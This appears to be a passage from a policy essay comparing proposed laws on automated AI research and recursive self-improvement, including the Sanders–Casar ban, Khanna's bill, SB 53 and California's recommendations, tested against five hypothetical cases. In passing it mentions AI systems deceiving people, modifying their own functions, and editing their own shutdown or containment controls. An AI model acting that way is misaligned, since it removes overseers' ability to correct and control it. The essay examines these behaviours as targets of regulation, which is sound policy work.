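The bill lets the director define "frontier artificial intelligence system." The list of covered developers can therefore change without a new law, but companies can't tell in advance whether they will be on it.

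In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Whitesides says Washington is "flying blind" about how fast people are automating this work. Harrigan's office says participation in NIST's evaluations would stay voluntary and the bill would create no new mandates, according to the news site MeriTalk.

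A developer that dislikes the terms could therefore refuse the tests as well as the disclosures, and the government would know less than it does now. How likely this is depends on what companies gain from an agreement with NIST. The extra burden would be small for a company that already publishes its automation figures, as Anthropic does.

### Banning a capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules, and ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

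The first target seems to have narrowed during drafting. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models arguably fit that description. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

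Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, criticized the first version in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote on the day of the announcement, almost three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. His objection still applies under the narrower definition, because the ban would still be permanent.

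The threshold for the pause is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and it has the same advantage. A single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach it. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Automated AI research falls under the bill's clause on precursor characteristics. The clause lists six, and the first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including a system's capacity to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions. The last of these could cover a great deal of ordinary use, since many current agents rewrite their own prompts, save new tools for later, or edit their notes between tasks.

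### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would ban AI systems that already exist. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, so the ban depends on its list of characteristics. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment inside a company counts. Yet when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, then, the bill would ban systems that frontier developers already have. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties, which could reach 20 years in prison for individuals, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

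Much depends on whether "automate" means automating all of the research process or only part of it. If a system has to automate the whole process, no known model qualifies, since Anthropic reported in August that Claude did none of its research fully autonomously. If automating part of it is enough, current models clearly qualify. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. A court would look at the bill's text before a press release, and the text refers to automating "the process". That gives a defendant some support for arguing that the bill covers only full automation, though few companies would risk prison on that argument.

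"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply. METR's estimate implies that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by perhaps two thirds, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". The estimate also describes Anthropic as a whole, including its staff and chips. A student with the same model has no research program to accelerate, so it is unclear whose acceleration a court should measure when deciding what the model has the capacity to do.

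The closest thing to a reply from the sponsors came in September, two months before Schlangen's article. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and talked about the medical breakthroughs the technology could bring. This doesn't address Schlangen's complaint about the ban on precursor characteristics, which, as Schlangen describes it, lacks the compute threshold that applies to the pause. Sanders's argument could answer the complaint more directly. He told reporters that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On this view, the bill is meant to catch today's frontier models.

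That defense works for frontier developers but not for their customers. The characteristic belongs to the system, however it is used. If Claude has the capacity to accelerate AI research at Anthropic, it still has that capacity when it repairs a bank's fraud detector, and the bank is deploying it. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue the bank, but it would lose the tool because the developer could no longer sell it.

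According to the early summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so perhaps a developer could keep a model on the market by making it bad at AI research. The TasteVal results suggest this would be hard without making the model worse at other work.

### Banning an activity

A ban on an activity avoids this problem because the bank can keep its agent as long as the agent doesn't do what is banned. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took this approach in the Human Control Over AI Act, which he described to CNBC in September. Stan (2026) summarizes his account in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, but had not seen the bill. As he described it, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own, until federal safeguards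 exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab.

The ban on changing controls looks fairly easy to enforce, because an agent that edits its own shutdown procedure leaves a record, and hardly any ordinary task requires doing so. But an agent could do all of a company's AI research without touching its own controls. The word "own" is also a problem. If agents choose the scoring rule that will train the next model, they change that model's objectives, but a lawyer could argue that their own are unchanged.

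The ban on recursive self-improvement has the opposite weakness, in that it covers the right subject but the summary doesn't define the term. AI companies use the term so loosely that the ban could stop most of Anthropic's current research or none of it, depending on the definition.

Casar's narrower proposal has the same gap. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. If the skinny bill borrowed that bill's first precursor characteristic, it would still cover every customer of a capable model.

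California's recommendations include something close to a definition. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the article describes as a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input". The recommendations follow an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September amid alarm over AI incidents. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

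That wording is narrow enough to leave ordinary users alone, but developers could easily get around "without human input". One person who types "make the next model better at mathematics" has provided input, even if agents do everything else. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring that people choose the experiments or understand the results, but someone would then have to judge whether they did.

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who sees AI as a normal technology, favors a target similar to Casar's, the closed loop. He doesn't think the rise in research that Claude leads implies anything close to an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he thinks this bottleneck helps them stay in control. Fully closed loops could remove it, so he considers them a more important and tractable target than compute thresholds,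 superintelligence or harm thresholds. A closed loop is easier to define than superintelligence, but a regulator can find one only by seeing who made each decision, so a ban would have to require record-keeping.

### Five cases

Five examples make the differences easier to see. In the first, a bank's programmer asks a commercial coding agent to speed up a data loader. In the second, a student adapts a small open model on one graphics card. In the third, an academic group studies what happens inside an open model and has a coding agent write its analysis programs. In the fourth, a small firm leaves an agent running all weekend to choose and run experiments on small models. In the fifth, a frontier developer's agents choose the training experiments for its next model, and a manager signs off each week.

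These answers are interpretations of the published wording, or of summaries where no text is public. Casar's narrower ban has no wording to apply.

| Wording | Bank | Student | Academic group | Small firm | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, risk reports on internal use | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring Act, disclosure of AI's part in research | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it signs a testing agreement |
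| Sanders–Casar, ban on the research characteristic | Yes, if today's agents have it | Only if such an agent helps | Yes, if its agent or the model it studies has it | Yes, if its agent has it | Yes, if today's agents have it |
| Sanders–Casar, pause at 10^25 operations | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Khanna, ban on self-improvement | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Khanna, licensing of frontier models | No | No | No | No | Yes |
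| California, cap on recursive self-improvement | No | No | No | Probably not | No, while people have input |

The rules that depend on the developer separate the five cases clearly, but they would give the same answers if people at the frontier developer chose every experiment themselves. In that case, only what the company reports under the Monitoring Act would change. The ban on the research characteristic has the opposite problem because it treats all users of a capable agent alike.

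The academic group might be worse off than the bank under that ban. The group needs to download a model to study its internals, so it possesses the system as well as using it. If the best open models have the characteristic, the ban would stop some research that could make AI safer.

The small firm is the hardest case. Its work is closer in subject matter and autonomy to what people fear than most work at a frontier developer, because an agent is doing AI research unsupervised. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the small models it trains are not its successors. But if the agent is itself a small model and trains its own replacement, the firm may be breaking Khanna's ban. A prohibition on that would also cover many student projects, and a weekend of small experiments seems a poor reason for a criminal case. Some oversight may still be worthwhile, since researchers have found several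 important pretraining improvements with modest resources.

A definition could pick out only the last case by combining existing parts. It would apply to developers that meet the threshold in SB 53 and cover closed loops that improve general-purpose models, including loops in which a manager only approves the result. It would miss a start-up that runs such loops for one of these developers, unless it also covered research that the developer pays for.

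### Good enough for reporting

A definition can be too loose for a ban and still good enough for reporting, because mistakes in a reporting rule do much less harm. Suppose a definition covers 1,000 organizations and only 10 do the research that lawmakers care about. A ban would stop legitimate work at the other 990. A report that takes 20 hours to prepare would waste 19,800 hours across those 990, or about ten years of one person's working time, but none of them would have to abandon a project.

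Uncertainty about what a rule covers also matters more when the rule bans research than when it requires reporting. A company that can't tell whether it has to report can send the report anyway. If it can't tell whether its research is illegal, the safe choice is to stop, and the fact that safety researchers stayed away from Fable 5 suggests that people do respond this way. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what is forbidden. A vague word like "greatly" is therefore much more likely to cause trouble in a criminal law than in a disclosure agreement.

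Reporting under a loose definition can also help lawmakers write a better one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave people unprotected. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own risk practices and officials checking their claims. A few years of reports could show whether closed loops are rare, where people still intervene, and which thresholds companies could easily avoid.

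The first limit of this argument is that different companies' figures may not be comparable. Suppose two developers have identical research habits, but one counts any approval as human review and reports that 5 percent of its work went unreviewed, while the other counts only line-by-line reading and reports 60 percent. Both reports would be honest, but ranking the companies by them would be meaningless. The Monitoring Act partly solves this by letting NIST ask for the method. Each company's figures would still show a trend as long as it kept measuring in the same way.

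SB 53 and the Monitoring Act can be vague about the activity partly because they define fairly tightly who must report, so only a handful of companies have to describe it. A rule that made everyone disclose AI use that "facilitates" AI research would cover chip designers, universities and small firms running weekend experiments, and the few important reports could get lost among thousands of useless ones. Newsroom America describes baseline safety standards for "all AI developers" as part of California's recommendations. If legislators took that phrase literally, it would include a student with one graphics card.

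Reporting rules also need tighter definitions once a report can trigger a restriction. California's recommendations would expand incident reporting and create a power to cap self-improvement. If the state later used reported automation figures to decide when to impose a cap, a company close to the limit would have an incentive to interpret "without human input" as narrowly as possible. The definition would then need to be about as precise as one for a ban, or auditors would need access to the underlying records.

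The strongest objection to starting with reports is that there may not be time to learn from them. AI-led research at Anthropic has grown rapidly. A California bill introduced in January and passed on the usual schedule would take effect the following January, and legislators would need at least another year to collect reports and write a ban based on them. Someone who expects fully automated research within two years could reasonably accept a clumsy ban now.

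Lawmakers could shorten the delay by letting an agency restrict closed loops now and define them later from companies' reports. Khanna's plan and California's recommended cap both move in this direction, and the Monitoring Act already lets an official define "frontier". The agency could then revise its definition as quickly as Anthropic revises its filter. But companies would be less certain what the law requires, and unelected officials would decide where ordinary AI use ends.
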